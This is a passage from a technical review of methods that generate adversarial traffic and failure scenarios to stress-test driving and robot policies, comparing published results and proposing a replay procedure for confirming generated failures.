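In an open-loop test, the tested car follows a fixed path, usually the recorded one, and the generator only has to put another car in its way. In a closed-loop test, the policy keeps observing and acting, so it can brake or swerve.

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, measured how much collision rates depend on whether the target car can react, using methods without diffusion. CAT, which samples possible paths for another car and favours those likely to cause a collision, hit a car replaying its recorded path 94.9% of the time, but hit a car driven by a reinforcement learning policy, which could react, 30.3% of the time. Their own method dropped from 76.2% to 28.4%. A high collision rate in open-loop tests, where the target car replays its path, may therefore show only that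 the generator can hit a car that never reacts.

Open-loop scores can also rank planners wrongly. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) compared several versions of DiffusionDrive, a planner that learned from recorded driving. The version with the lowest open-loop collision rate had been trained on adversarial scenes that weren't aimed at any particular planner. In closed loop, it crashed in 38.8% of runs, slightly more than the original planner's 37.5%.

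### AdvDiffuser and Safe-Sim

*AdvDiffuser* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2024) was an early use of guided diffusion to control the traffic around a driving policy. Its diffusion model generates a compact code for each vehicle, which a decoder turns into steering and acceleration. A second, smaller network predicts future collisions, and its gradient guides the denoising. To attack a different planner, a tester only has to retrain the smaller network.

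Xie and colleagues tested a rule-based planner in closed loop on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded drives of 20 seconds each. Replaying the recorded traffic caused collisions in 8.5% of scenes, because the recorded cars don't respond when the tested car departs from its original path. AdvDiffuser raised this to 11.0%. AdvSim, an older method that searches directly for harmful movements, reached 18.5%, but its surrounding cars were less realistic. They crashed into each other or left the road more often, and their speeds and accelerations were further from the recorded ones.

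*Safe-Sim* (2024) also put guided adversaries into closed-loop simulation and gave the tester more control over how they attack. According to *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (Pal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), *Safe-Sim* focuses on intersections and guides its adversaries with proposed paths.

### Steering only a few cars

Pushing every car in a busy scene toward a crash makes the whole scene look wrong. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, therefore steer only a few. Their program

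1. runs the scene without guidance and estimates how soon each pair of vehicles would collide;
2. finds groups of vehicles that are all at risk of colliding with one another, and picks those that appear in such groups most often;
3. uses a small language model to reject vehicles that are off the road, parked out of the way or unlikely to cross the tested car's route;
4. sketches a rough plan, in which a distant car may crowd a second car that then gets in the tested car's way;
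5. generates the traffic, blending the rough plan into the sample partway through denoising.

At each denoising step, guidance adds the push

$$u = -g^2\left(\nabla V_{\text{feas}} + \eta\, M\, \nabla V_{\text{adv}}\right)$$

Here $g$ is the noise level. The penalty $V_{\text{feas}}$ applies to all vehicles and is high when they break physical limits or traffic rules. The term $V_{\text{adv}}$ falls as the planned failure gets closer, and the mask $M$ restricts its effect to the chosen vehicles. The tester sets the strength η directly rather than fixing a KL budget like the one Foffano and colleagues used.

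Guo and colleagues compared this with several earlier methods. STRIVE, from *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021), searches the compact codes of a traffic model that doesn't use diffusion. DiffScene, from Xu, Petiushko and colleagues (2025), is a guided diffusion method. CTG is a diffusion model for controllable traffic in general. Guo and colleagues also extended Safe-Sim to control several cars.

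| Data set | Method | Collision rate | Runs with a vehicle off the road | Realism score | Impact speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Evaluation as Evolution | 60.3% | 0.14% | 0.743 | 4.7 |
| | STRIVE | 51.3% | 3.31% | 0.612 | 7.0 |
| | Safe-Sim, extended | 37.1% | 0.26% | 0.739 | 17.6 |
| | DiffScene | 31.4% | 0.38% | 0.733 | 26.1 |
| | CTG | 1.2% | 0.20% | 0.801 | 4.1 |
| nuPlan | Evaluation as Evolution | 78.6% | 1.69% | 0.898 | 21.8 |
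| | Safe-Sim, extended | 57.1% | 2.29% | 0.879 | 22.8 |

The new method caused the most collisions on both data sets and had the fewest runs with a vehicle off the road. It had not been trained on nuPlan, a collection of 1,500 hours of human driving, but the extended Safe-Sim was the only other method it was compared with there.

The realism score measures how closely statistics of the simulated motion match those of real traffic, and higher is better. It is a fairly weak check on whether an attack is realistic, because a car can brake and turn at ordinary rates while doing something no sensible driver would do, such as following the tested car from lane to lane.

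### More collisions or more realism

Guo and colleagues also removed parts of the guidance to see what each contributed:

| Guidance | Collision rate | Runs with a vehicle off the road | Realism score | Impact speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility only | 3.6% | 0.19% | 0.765 | 3.7 |
| Adversarial only | 87.9% | 1.44% | 0.729 | 17.0 |
| Both | 51.4% | 0.10% | 0.746 | 2.1 |
| Both, plus the rough plan | 57.1% | 0.31% | 0.785 | 6.6 |

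Adversarial guidance alone made the tested car crash in 87.9% of runs. Adding the feasibility terms cut this to 51.4% and nearly eliminated off-road driving. The off-road rate fell by only 1.3 percentage points, however, so nearly all the lost collisions must have come from runs in which every vehicle stayed on the road. The feasibility terms evidently made the attacks much gentler as well as more lawful, since the average impact speed fell from 17 metres per second (about 60 km/h) to 2.1 (under 8 km/h). A tester who wants to know about serious crashes might reasonably weaken these terms and inspect the results by hand.

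The same trade-off appears with other methods. When Nie and colleagues increased the weight on causing a crash, the success rate against a replayed car rose from 16% to 76%, but a penalty for unnatural behaviour more than quadrupled.

A separate test compared ways of choosing the attacking cars. Choosing them at random gave a collision rate of 28.6%, and choosing them by risk group gave 31.4%. Adding the language model's check, which rejects cars that couldn't plausibly get in the way, raised the rate to 53.6%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the check, although the analysis of risk groups is the more elaborate part of the method.

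These follow-up tests were probably small. All their collision rates are multiples of 1/140, which would fit 20 scenes run with seven random seeds each. If so, the rough plan's apparent gain, from 51.4% to 57.1%, amounts to eight extra collisions and could easily be chance.

### Three drivers and a round of fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues tested three driving policies, all rule-based or hybrid, and none was trained with reinforcement learning. One follows rules for choosing among lanes, another uses the Intelligent Driver Model, and the third, BITS, combines learned and hand-designed parts. At the same attack strength, the first two crashed in 51.4% of runs and BITS in 25.7%.

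However, BITS crashed at an average impact speed of 19.7 metres per second, compared with about 2 for the others. Its impact speeds also add up to more than four times the lane-rule driver's total. Merely avoiding low-speed collisions would have raised BITS's average, but it could not have pushed the total above the lane-rule driver's. BITS therefore seems to have a weakness at high speed, which a tester who compared only collision rates would miss.

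Guo and colleagues then used the generated crashes to fine-tune the lane-rule driver. On the scenes used for tuning, its collision rate fell by 100% under mild attacks and by 43% under stronger ones. Part of the improvement carried over to held-out scenes, where the rate fell by between 30% and 37.5%. The researchers report that the car's mean acceleration on those held-out scenes fell by 98% and 131%, which they interpret as more cautious driving. But if mean acceleration measures how hard the car has to manoeuvre, as they say elsewhere, it can't fall by more than 100%. The reported figures are negative, and may instead mean that the driver accelerated and braked more.

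### Drivers trained by reinforcement learning

Xu and colleagues tested DiffScene in CARLA, a driving simulator, on driving policies trained with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, SAC, PPO and TD3. The tests covered three situations that often precede real crashes, with 100 scenarios for each. The policies never crashed without an adversary, but they crashed in 79% to 87% of runs, depending on the situation, when DiffScene controlled one other car. The best earlier methods caused crashes in 68% to 73% of runs.

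The guidance steers the attacking car to approach and hit the tested car, stop it from completing its route, and stay near a normal speed. A second network predicts a combined score for these aims from the attacking car's trajectory. Xu and colleagues generated the attacks against a substitute SAC driver and then ran them against the three real targets, so the attacks did not require access to the target's network. They varied the number of guidance steps within each denoising step from 0 to 30. More guidance steps caused more collisions and moved the attacking car further from normal paths.

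Xu and colleagues trained DiffScene's diffusion model on 6,995 trajectories they collected from reinforcement learning drivers in CARLA, not on human traffic. When they report that its attacks look more natural than those of earlier methods, they mean closer to how such a policy drives. Even on speed, a simple measure, the attacking car was within one metre per second of normal less than half the time, partly because it had to accelerate from rest.

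A collision rate depends on both the driver and the attack. The scenes, simulators and attackers all differ from those Guo and colleagues used, so the results don't establish that these drivers are weaker than the ones they tested. DiffScene itself caused collisions in only 31.4% of runs in the nuScenes comparison.

### Cut-ins against two learned planners

Pal and colleagues used one pretrained diffusion model both to plan the tested car's path and to control an adversary. The adversary either cut in front of the tested car and then braked, or braked and then cut in. The other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model. The two planners tested had learned by imitating human driving in nuPlan.

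| Planner | nuPlan score, no adversary | nuPlan score, adversary | At-fault collisions, no adversary | At-fault collisions, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Diffusion Planner | 80.5 | 67.3 | 4% | 23% |
| New version | 84.7 | 54.0 | 4% | 26% |

The new planner scored higher in ordinary traffic and lower under attack. Pal and colleagues conclude that a better score on a standard benchmark doesn't guarantee robustness. The drop in overall score supports this, but the collision rates of 23% and 26% hardly do, because the test used 25 hand-picked scenes and the difference amounts to less than one scene.

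Some planners may also be easier for the attacker to predict than others. Xie and colleagues found that attacks tend to work best on planners built like the attacker's own model, and suggest this is because the attacker predicts those planners more accurately. An attacker based on one of the tested planners could therefore have an advantage against that planner.

In the replays, both planners only braked. They never tried to steer around the adversary in the cut-in and braking scenes, and braking did not help at intersections when another car was about to cross their path. This finding is more specific than the scores, and an engineer can act on it even if it comes from only a few scenes.

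### Crashes that no driver could have avoided

A guided car can cause the kind of last-moment crash that Lee and colleagues warned about. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues measure how many of their collisions were like this. Pal and colleagues count only collisions for which the tested car was at fault. They also aim the adversary at where the tested car will be a little later, which makes sudden, unavoidable impacts less likely.

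Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, check whether the tested policy is to blame for each collision. They keep the adversary's path fixed, replace the tested policy with a model of a careful and competent driver, and run the scene again. If the careful driver avoids the crash, they blame the tested policy. Their main driver model comes from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. It reacts after 0.75 seconds, brakes at up to 6 metres per second squared and never steers off the original path.

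Their generator, CARS, starts from a diffusion model of traffic and fine-tunes it by reinforcement learning instead of steering each denoising step. They tested it on a planner that is itself a diffusion model, and applied the same check to collisions from earlier methods:

| Method | Collisions a careful driver would have avoided | Time steps at which the adversary broke physical limits |
|---|---|---|
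| CARS | 88.7% (362 of 408) | 0.04% |
| Safe-Sim | 44.8% (13 of 29) | 12.9% |
| STRIVE | 7.3% (30 of about 410) | 36.4% |

STRIVE and CARS produced about the same number of collisions, but CARS produced twelve times as many that count against the planner. The Safe-Sim figure is based on too few collisions to be precise.

Before an attack, STRIVE guards against pointless crashes by discarding scenes in which the tested car barely moves and is a "sitting duck". The results show that such a filter achieves little when it examines only the scene beforehand and not the resulting crash.

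During fine-tuning, CARS rewards the adversary for closing in steadily as well as for the crash itself. The reward has no term for blame, but a steady approach gives the tested car time to respond. Of the 362 avoidable collisions, the reference driver needed only comfortable braking to avoid 129, so the tested planner was failing in some fairly easy situations. Another 26 required something close to an emergency stop.

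The share of collisions judged avoidable depends on the reference driver. Two alternative references would have avoided 79.7% and 97.1% of the CARS collisions, and 73.8% were avoidable under all three references. At roundabouts, the main reference avoided only 57.5%, probably because braking is often the wrong response there. Since the main reference never steers, its figures are a lower limit on how many collisions some driver could have avoided.

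*RiskStage* (2026) tries combinations of speed changes and sideways movements for the tested car, and keeps a generated collision only if one of them would have avoided the crash without causing another. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses a quicker rule, which counts a collision as avoidable if, at some moment in the last two seconds, the car had five metres of free space to one side or enough clear road ahead to stop. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), stopping takes about 19 metres under this rule. The rule ignores reaction time, and a delay of 0.75 seconds would add another 11 metres, so it will count some unavoidable crashes as avoidable. *Teach-to-Crash* describes the result as weak evidence.

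A tester can also compare the policy with another planner under the same attack. *World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) does this when training a planner, using the difference between the two planners' scores, called regret. An attack that defeats both equally produces no regret, so training doesn't focus on hopeless cases. But the reference planner is a frozen copy of the original, so it keeps the original's weaknesses. If both planners fail to brake for a car that any careful driver would have stopped for, the regret is still zero.

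## How can a tester tell a real weakness from a trajectory the model invented?

The most reliable way is to replay the failure by running the real policy from the same starting state, in a trusted simulator or on a real robot, and seeing whether it fails there too. The tests with generated disturbances and guided traffic needed no separate replay, because a simulator computed every crash. When a learned model generates the states or camera images, the tester has to replay the failures separately. Replaying can't find real failures that the model never generates, so those need a different check.

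### How false and missed failures arise

A generated failure can be false because the trajectory breaks the laws of physics, the network that scores it is wrong, or it enters states where the model has no data and its predictions are guesses. The model also misses real failures when its training data contains no examples of them.

| Problem | Example with the hopper | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible transition | The foot sinks through the floor and the torso drops | Play the generated actions in the simulator and compare the states |
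| Fooled scorer | The hopper stays up, but the return network predicts a very low return | Score the trajectory again with the real reward rule or a separate judge |
| States outside the training data | The torso spins faster than in any recorded run, and the model guesses what follows | Measure how far the states are from the training data |
| Event missing from the training data | No recorded run includes a slip, so the model never generates one | See whether the model can reproduce failures that are known to be real |

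The problems in the first three rows often occur together, but they have different remedies. The model's prediction about an unfamiliar state may be right, so a tester should replay such trajectories before discarding them.

Seo (2026), in *Robust Visuomotor Policy Learning in Uncertain World Models*, distinguishes two reasons why a model's prediction can differ from what happens. The model may not have learned enough to predict the outcome, or the outcome may depend on chance. A stress test should search through the outcomes that chance allows without exploiting gaps in what the model has learned, but a low predicted return could come from either. Seo uses a separate method for each. One estimates the model's uncertainty and flags predictions whose uncertainty exceeds a calibrated threshold. The other, StressDream, searches for bad outcomes that could occur by chance.

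### Steering by choosing the initial noise

*STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) develops the method for video world models. These models take recent camera images and a planned sequence of robot actions, and generate the images that would follow. The sampler adds no new noise while it denoises, so with the same inputs, the same initial noise always produces the same video. A tester can therefore choose which future the model generates by choosing that noise.

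The program

1. draws random noise $\epsilon$ and generates a video $o$ from it;
2. gives the video to a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, with a question such as whether the coffee beans have spilled;
3. computes a score, $C_{\text{sem}} = \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$, from the probabilities of the two answers;
4. shifts the noise in the direction that should raise the score, with a correction that keeps it looking random;
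5. repeats this 10 or 20 times and keeps the video with the highest score.

The shift in step 4 is

$$\epsilon \leftarrow \epsilon + \eta\left[\beta\,\nabla_{o}\, C_{\text{sem}}(o) + \nabla_{\epsilon}\, C_{\text{pla}}(\epsilon)\right]$$

where η and β are fixed step sizes and $C_{\text{pla}}$ is the correction. The first gradient is a shortcut. An exact calculation would work backwards through all 50 denoising steps to find out how each noise value affects the video. Seo and colleagues instead take the direction in which the *video* should change and apply it to the noise. This sounds too crude to work, but on the smaller of their two large models, where they could also compute the exact gradient, the shortcut raised the score and the exact gradient didn't. They suspect that limited numerical precision spoils the exact gradient over so many steps.

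Classifier guidance pushes the sample at every denoising step, whereas StressDream does not change the denoising steps. So if StressDream's initial noise could have come from a normal random draw, the unsteered model could have generated the same video.

### Why the noise has to look random

The driving model in these experiments starts from a block of 921,600 noise values. When a block contains $D$ independent standard normal values, its squared length is close to $D$, so its length is close to $\sqrt{D}$, which is 960 here. The standard deviation of the length is only about 0.7, however large $D$ is. Practically every noise block used in training therefore had a length between 957 and 963.

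As with the disturbance sequences, the noise block with the highest probability density is all zeros, and no random draw will come near it. An optimiser that only avoids low density could drift toward zero, and the denoising network would then receive an input unlike any it was trained on. In examples from Seo and colleagues, noise like this turned people into blurs or vehicles.

Length alone is too weak a test, because a block can have length 960 and still contain stripes or a smooth gradient. The correction $C_{\text{pla}}$ therefore penalises three things:

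- a length far from $\sqrt{D}$;
- correlations between values, checked by shuffling the block, cutting it into short pieces and comparing their covariance with that of independent noise;
- uneven energy across spatial frequencies, which would appear as smooth patches or ripples.

If the length still strays by more than 3, the program rescales the block to $\sqrt{D}$.

These tests keep the noise typical, but they don't limit how improbable the chosen future is. Suppose spilling depends on one direction in the noise space, spread thinly over all 921,600 values, and the optimiser shifts the noise by ten standard deviations along it. A random draw would essentially never be that far along this direction. Yet the length changes only from 960 to about 960.05, and the other two statistics barely change either.

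The published settings allow shifts of this size. Each update has length at most 1, and 20 iterations include 19 updates between the first video and the last, so the noise can move by up to 19 standard deviations if every update points the same way. A shift that large would use about 180 nats, compared with 2.30 for the low-return sampler of Foffano and colleagues at α = 0.1. The actual updates may be much less aligned, and some of the events may be fairly common anyway. But StressDream gives no upper limit on how rare its failures are, so a tester who needs one has to estimate the probability separately.

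The search also stays close to the starting noise, since a movement of 19 is small compared with the distance of about 1,360 between two random blocks for the driving model. A tester looking for several kinds of failure should start from several random blocks.

### A car that sometimes turns the wrong way

Seo and colleagues first tested the method on a problem whose correct answer they could calculate. A simulated car moves at one metre per second and steers every 0.05 seconds, but its steering command sometimes flips between left and right. The car fails if it enters a circle of radius 0.25 metres. They trained a small diffusion model on 4,000 random runs, then used it to predict which of 5,000 new action sequences could end in failure. Because the actions were random, the experiment tested only the world model and the technique for steering it toward failures, not a policy.

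For the true answers, they simulated each action sequence 10,000 times and labelled it risky if any of those runs failed. By this standard, 2,147 sequences were risky and 2,853 were safe. The project's web page, *Naughty Dubins Car*, gives the results. StressDream found 88.8% of the risky sequences and correctly passed 92.8% of the safe ones. (The page gives the chance of a flip as 0.4, while the paper gives 0.2.)

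Classifier guidance and StressDream without its noise penalties both found slightly more of the risky sequences, but they also wrongly flagged far more of the safe ones. In the trajectories they generated, the car came closer to the circle, on average, than the real dynamics allow. Taking the best of ten random samples raised few false alarms but missed many real failures, because a run contains up to 100 steps and a crash may need an unlucky flip at several of them.

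A separate generative model measured how far the generated states were from the training data, with higher scores meaning further away:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 167.1 |
| StressDream | 171.7 |
| StressDream without the frequency penalty | 172.2 |
| StressDream without the correlation penalty | 187.3 |
| Classifier guidance | 194.5 |
| StressDream without the length penalty | 206.1 |
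| StressDream without any penalty | 696.6 |

The frequency penalty made almost no difference in this small system, where the noise has only 1,024 values. Classifier guidance acts after the initial noise is drawn, so that noise was ordinary and checking it would have found nothing wrong. A tester who uses guidance has to check the generated states.

In this comparison, the network that scored safety was trained only on clean states, so the program had to estimate a clean state from each noisy one before it could calculate a push. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this can bias the result. Foffano and colleagues avoided this problem by training their return network on noisy trajectories, so the comparison doesn't show that every form of guidance is flawed.

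Some of StressDream's false alarms may also be real failures. Suppose a crash requires flips at eight particular steps, each with probability 0.2. It would happen about 2.6 times in a million runs, and 10,000 simulations would miss it 97% of the time. The sequence would then count as safe, and a method that found the crash would be scored as raising a false alarm.

A smaller share of alarms is correct when failures are rare. In this test, 43% of the sequences were risky, and about 90% of StressDream's alarms were correct. If only 1% were risky, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give 89 correct alarms and 713 false ones for every 10,000 sequences, so only 11% of the alarms would be correct. A competent policy's failure rate is much closer to 1% than to 43%, so a tester can't skip the replay even with a method this accurate.

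### Spills, dropped blocks and collisions

Nobody can calculate the right answer for a robot arm, so Seo and colleagues compared generated videos with what had really happened. They took 100 recorded runs in which the arm failed at one of six tasks, such as stacking blocks or lifting an open bag of coffee beans. They gave the world model Ctrl-World the first images and recorded actions from each run, and people judged whether the generated video showed a failure. Steering raised recall, the share of failures that the model reproduced, from 54% to 94%. The action sequences were fixed, so no policy reacted to the generated images.

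Recall doesn't measure false alarms, so a model that always predicted failure would have a recall of 100%. StressDream also generated failures for some recorded runs that had succeeded. Seo and colleagues argue that these shouldn't all count as errors, because a run can succeed by luck, and many of the flagged runs looked risky to them. This is reasonable, but one recorded success isn't enough to show whether a run was safe or lucky. If someone repeated the same actions on the arm 20 times and the beans never spilled, the alarm would probably be false.

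The scorer was a weak point in the method. The vision-language model was much worse at recognising failures with one camera view than with three. Standard versions were unreliable on driving scenes, so Seo and colleagues scored those with a version trained on driving videos and a second kind of scorer. They warn that optimisation can raise the score without meaningfully changing the video, so they never used the same scorer to steer a video and to evaluate it. People evaluated the robot videos, and separate AI models evaluated the driving ones. A tester who steers with a learned return network also needs a separate way to evaluate the results.

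For driving, the world model was Vista, which generates 2.5 seconds of forward-facing camera video. Seo and colleagues steered two versions toward collisions, one with extra training that included recorded crashes and one that had never trained on crashes. The version without crash data couldn't generate a convincing collision even when steered, and its steered samples scored lower than unsteered samples from the other version. In one example, the car ahead disappeared instead of being hit.

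Seo and colleagues take this as evidence that the method stays within what the model has learned and doesn't force it to invent events. The evidence supports that, but the collisions were possible on the road. A driving policy tested in the version without crash data would appear never to crash, however badly it drove and however much the tester steered the model. This is a problem for a method meant to find failures that nobody has recorded, because the failures have to be in the training data first.

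The last experiment used the generated failures to improve π0.5, a policy trained on demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. Seo and colleagues took 40 successful demonstrations for each of the six tasks and steered a generated version of each demonstration toward failure. If the generated version still succeeded, the demonstration kept a weight of 1 in further training. If it failed, the demonstration got a weight of 0.1. The resulting policy had a success rate of 71% over 20 runs per task, compared with 39% for the policy without this reweighting.

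All the demonstrations had succeeded in reality, so the world model must have detected something that the recorded outcomes didn't show and that affected performance on the robot. This is indirect evidence that many of the generated failures were real. The evidence would be stronger with a control that gave low weights to the same number of demonstrations, chosen at random or by unsteered sampling. The weights also affected how often training used each demonstration, so the flagged ones contributed almost nothing, and the policy may have improved partly because the remaining examples were more consistent.

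Seo and colleagues use "plausible" to mean that the world model could have generated the outcome from ordinary noise, and they say this doesn't guarantee physical plausibility. If the unsteered model generates impossible videos, StressDream can steer toward them. It also can't produce real events that are absent from the model's training. Steering is slow, taking about half an hour on a high-end graphics processor to run 20 iterations on one driving video.

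### How accurately world models reproduce failures

A tester therefore needs to know how well the world model predicts failures before anyone steers it. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for seven video world models. Its main tests used 20 tasks and five policies in RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots. As in the StressDream experiments, most of the policies were trained by imitation. Three were versions of π0.5 trained on different amounts of data.

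Each policy ran 50 times per task in the simulator and then from the same starting conditions in each world model, where it chose its actions from generated images. Any error in an image could therefore change what the policy did next, in effect acting as an accidental observation attack. If a generated cup drifts to the left, the policy will reach to the left and miss, even though it responded correctly to the image it received.

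Zhang and colleagues sorted the failures into planning failures, such as reaching for the wrong object, and execution failures, such as dropping the right one. They compared how often each kind occurred in the simulator and in the world model. The average error was between 15.9 and 33.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Two runs of the simulator differed by 6.1 points, so chance explains only a small part of the error.

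The world models were even worse at locating failures within a task. In a task where the robot arranges blocks by size, a policy called FastWAM failed to grasp the small block in 66% of its simulator runs and failed to place it in 16%. In the world model DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer relying on the generated runs would have worked on placing, although grasping was the bigger problem in the simulator.

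Across all tasks, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the policies that failed most often at a given stage in the simulator also did so in the world model. The correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.10, compared with 0.90 for a repeat run of the simulator. The world model that best predicted overall success rates had a correlation of 0.60 for those rates but only 0.05 for failures by stage. A good match in success rates is therefore not evidence that the generated failures resemble the real ones.

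The third test is the closest to a stress test. Zhang and colleagues looked for small changes in a scene that made a policy much less reliable. They chose 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions where a policy's success rate in the simulator differed by at least 30 percentage points. In one pair, turning a bottle from −60° to −80° cut the success rate from 100% to zero. Four of the seven world models predicted the policy would do better after the turn, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 points.

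Across 60 pairs and seven models, 400 of the 420 predictions (95.2%) understated the size of the change. Some of this imbalance comes from the choice of pairs, because a model can't overstate a drop from 100% to zero. But the average errors ranged from 46 to 72 points, depending on the model and the type of change, whereas repeat runs of the simulator differed by 2 points or less. The models also often got the direction wrong. The best of them identified the less reliable condition in 69% of pairs that differed in position, 59% for orientation and 76% for size, where guessing would give about 50%.

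These models weren't steered. Steering toward failure would presumably have produced more failures in both conditions of each pair, but not necessarily more in the condition where the policy really fails more often. A tester who searches with such a model may find failures with the bottle at −60°, where the policy always succeeds, and nothing unusual at −80°.

Both studies tested Ctrl-World. On pairs that differed in orientation, it identified the less reliable condition only 36% of the time and had the largest error of the seven models. The 94% recall in the StressDream experiments is compatible with this result because those experiments used a version trained further on 100 to 250 runs of each task, including failures, and tested only whether a failure could occur. High recall on familiar tasks is therefore not a reason to trust the model in a new scene.

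### Finding where the world model is wrong

A tester can also search for the world model's errors directly, before testing any policy in it. In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) search for starting conditions and opening actions that are valid in the real environment but that the model predicts badly. A fixed policy supplies the remaining actions, and the search measures the gap between the model's predictions and what actually happens. The failures it finds are therefore errors in the world model and aren't evidence about the policy.

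The search program fits a statistical model to the errors found so far, then tries both distant conditions that might be bad and small changes to the worst known ones. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, with 12,016 possible starting conditions and 64 tries per search, it found a severe error in 54.7% of searches, compared with 10.9% for random search and 40.6% for a standard optimiser.

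The search picks the highest errors from noisy measurements, so some of its finds will be flukes. Shi and colleagues therefore freeze the list, then retest each condition with new random seeds. They also test neighbouring conditions, each of which differs by one step in one setting. The average error was 1.25 around the worst conditions, compared with at most 0.61 around ordinary ones, so the model was wrong in whole regions, not just at isolated points.

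A map like this would help a tester decide which generated failures to replay first. A failure is more likely to be real if it starts in a region where the world model predicts well. A failure that starts where the model predicts poorly may still be real, but the generated trajectory is little evidence of that.

### A replay procedure

The checks above can be combined into a procedure for the failures that a generator produces:

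1. Freeze the list of generated failures. Write down what counts as a failure and which disturbances and physics settings are allowed.
2. Reset a trusted simulator to the start state of the first generated failure.
3. Run the real policy under nominal conditions and let it choose its own actions.
4. If it doesn't fail, search the allowed disturbances and settings for one that makes it fail in the same way.
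5. Repeat any failure with new random seeds and slightly different start states.
6. Do the same for the rest of the list, and for an equal number of ordinary start states.
7. Report the share of generated failures that the replays confirmed.

Resetting the hopper is easy because the policy's inputs include everything that affects the motion. Resetting from a video is harder. Images of a coffee bag don't show how full it is, for example, so the tester has to add the amount of coffee to the list of settings to vary. On a real robot, someone has to put the objects back by hand, and small differences in placement are unavoidable.

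The policy must choose its own actions in step 3, since it might not choose the generated ones. Replaying the generated actions in the simulator is a useful separate diagnosis. If the simulated states soon depart from the generated ones under the same actions and conditions, the world model's physics is wrong. If the states match but the policy would have acted differently, the problem is in the action matching. The run should also continue for a second or two past the generated segment, in case the fall comes just after it.

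A tester can most easily cheat by accident in step 4, because a strong enough shove will make any hopper fall over. The tester therefore has to fix the limits on friction, added weight and shoves in advance, preferably with stated probabilities, and should count only the same kind of failure as a match, not just any fall. The search methods for disturbances can be used for this step, and they can also give the likelihood of the disturbance.

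The ordinary start states in step 6 show how much of the result comes from the replay search. Suppose the search makes the hopper fall from 30 of 100 generated start states and 28 of 100 ordinary ones. The generator has contributed almost nothing, even though 30 of its failures count as confirmed. If the hopper fell from only 2 of the ordinary states, the generator would have found states where the policy is more vulnerable.

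The number of replays matters when failures depend on chance. If a policy fails in one run out of ten from a given state, ten replays will miss the failure 35% of the time. It takes 29 replays to bring that below 5%. Finding no failure doesn't prove that the model invented it, because the cause may be something the simulator leaves out. "Unconfirmed" is a more accurate label for such cases.

Testers should report the share of generated failures that were confirmed, along with the total number generated and the steering strength. If 30 out of 100 are confirmed, the 95% confidence interval for that share is about 22% to 40%. If stronger steering produces many more generated failures but hardly any more confirmed ones, the extra failures are mostly the model's errors, and the tester should go back to milder steering.

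To check whether the generator misses real failures, the tester collects failures known to be real from logs, random simulation or earlier versions of the policy, and keeps some of them out of the generator's training data. The tester then checks whether the generator can produce the held-out failures from their start states, much as StressDream had to reproduce the 100 recorded failures of the robot arm. Ideally, the tester holds out whole categories, such as every slip or every collision from the left. A generator that can reproduce only the categories it trained on will probably miss new kinds of failure too, so if it finds no failures, that is weak evidence that the policy is safe.

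## Does training on adversarial trajectories make a policy more robust?

Training on adversarial trajectories probably makes a policy somewhat more robust to changed physics. In the most direct test, Foffano and colleagues trained simulated robots on low-return segments, and these robots mostly earned more under altered mass, friction and gravity than robots trained in other ways. But the evidence consists of average returns on five fairly simple tasks, and nobody in that study searched for ways to make the finished policies fail. (Fine-tuning on generated traffic and reweighting demonstrations with StressDream also improved the policies involved, but reinforcement learning had not trained either of those policies.)

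### The training loop

The method is called AD-RRL, short for Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning. The program repeats four steps:

1. It runs the current policy in the ordinary environment and stores the run.
2. It updates the diffusion model and the return network on the stored runs.
3. It generates ten-step segments steered toward low return, each starting from a stored state.
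4. It improves the policy on those segments with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The policy learns only from generated segments, so the real runs affect it only through the diffusion model. Repeating the loop keeps the diffusion model up to date. Once the hopper has learned to recover from one kind of stumble, the new runs include those recoveries, and the next batch of segments can be mostly about other situations.

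Foffano and colleagues trained policies on the hopper, HalfCheetah, the walker, Reacher (an arm that moves its fingertip to a target) and InvertedPendulum (a cart that balances a pole). They trained each policy for 1.5 million steps under normal physics, repeated the training five times, and changed the physics only when they tested the policies.

AD-RRL was compared with six other methods. One of them, PolyGRAD, uses the same kind of diffusion model without the adversarial guidance. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms with no world model, and CPPO adds a constraint on CVaR to PPO.

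The remaining two methods train on varied physics. DR-PPO combines PPO with domain randomisation, a common technique in robotics. The simulator draws physical parameters such as the robot's mass at random from a chosen range, and the policy learns to do well on average. M2TD3 also needs a chosen range, but trains the policy against the worst physics within it. With AD-RRL, engineers don't have to specify which parameters might change, which is useful when they can't list them in advance.

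### Returns under normal physics

A robust policy often gives up some performance in ordinary conditions. AD-RRL's policies mostly did not:

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-RRL | 3,280 ± 14 | 4,126 ± 247 | 4,358 ± 187 | −3.97 ± 0.13 |
| PolyGRAD | 3,347 ± 52 | 3,879 ± 626 | 3,489 ± 457 | −4.48 ± 0.13 |
| M2TD3 | 362 ± 14 | 3,117 ± 55 | 2,948 ± 599 | −21.28 ± 5.75 |
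| CPPO | 2,596 ± 298 | 2,173 ± 423 | 2,164 ± 511 | −6.06 ± 0.32 |
| DR-PPO | 2,316 ± 482 | 2,429 ± 559 | 2,385 ± 589 | −15.80 ± 1.44 |
| PPO | 2,999 ± 432 | 2,408 ± 546 | 1,894 ± 349 | −5.17 ± 0.57 |
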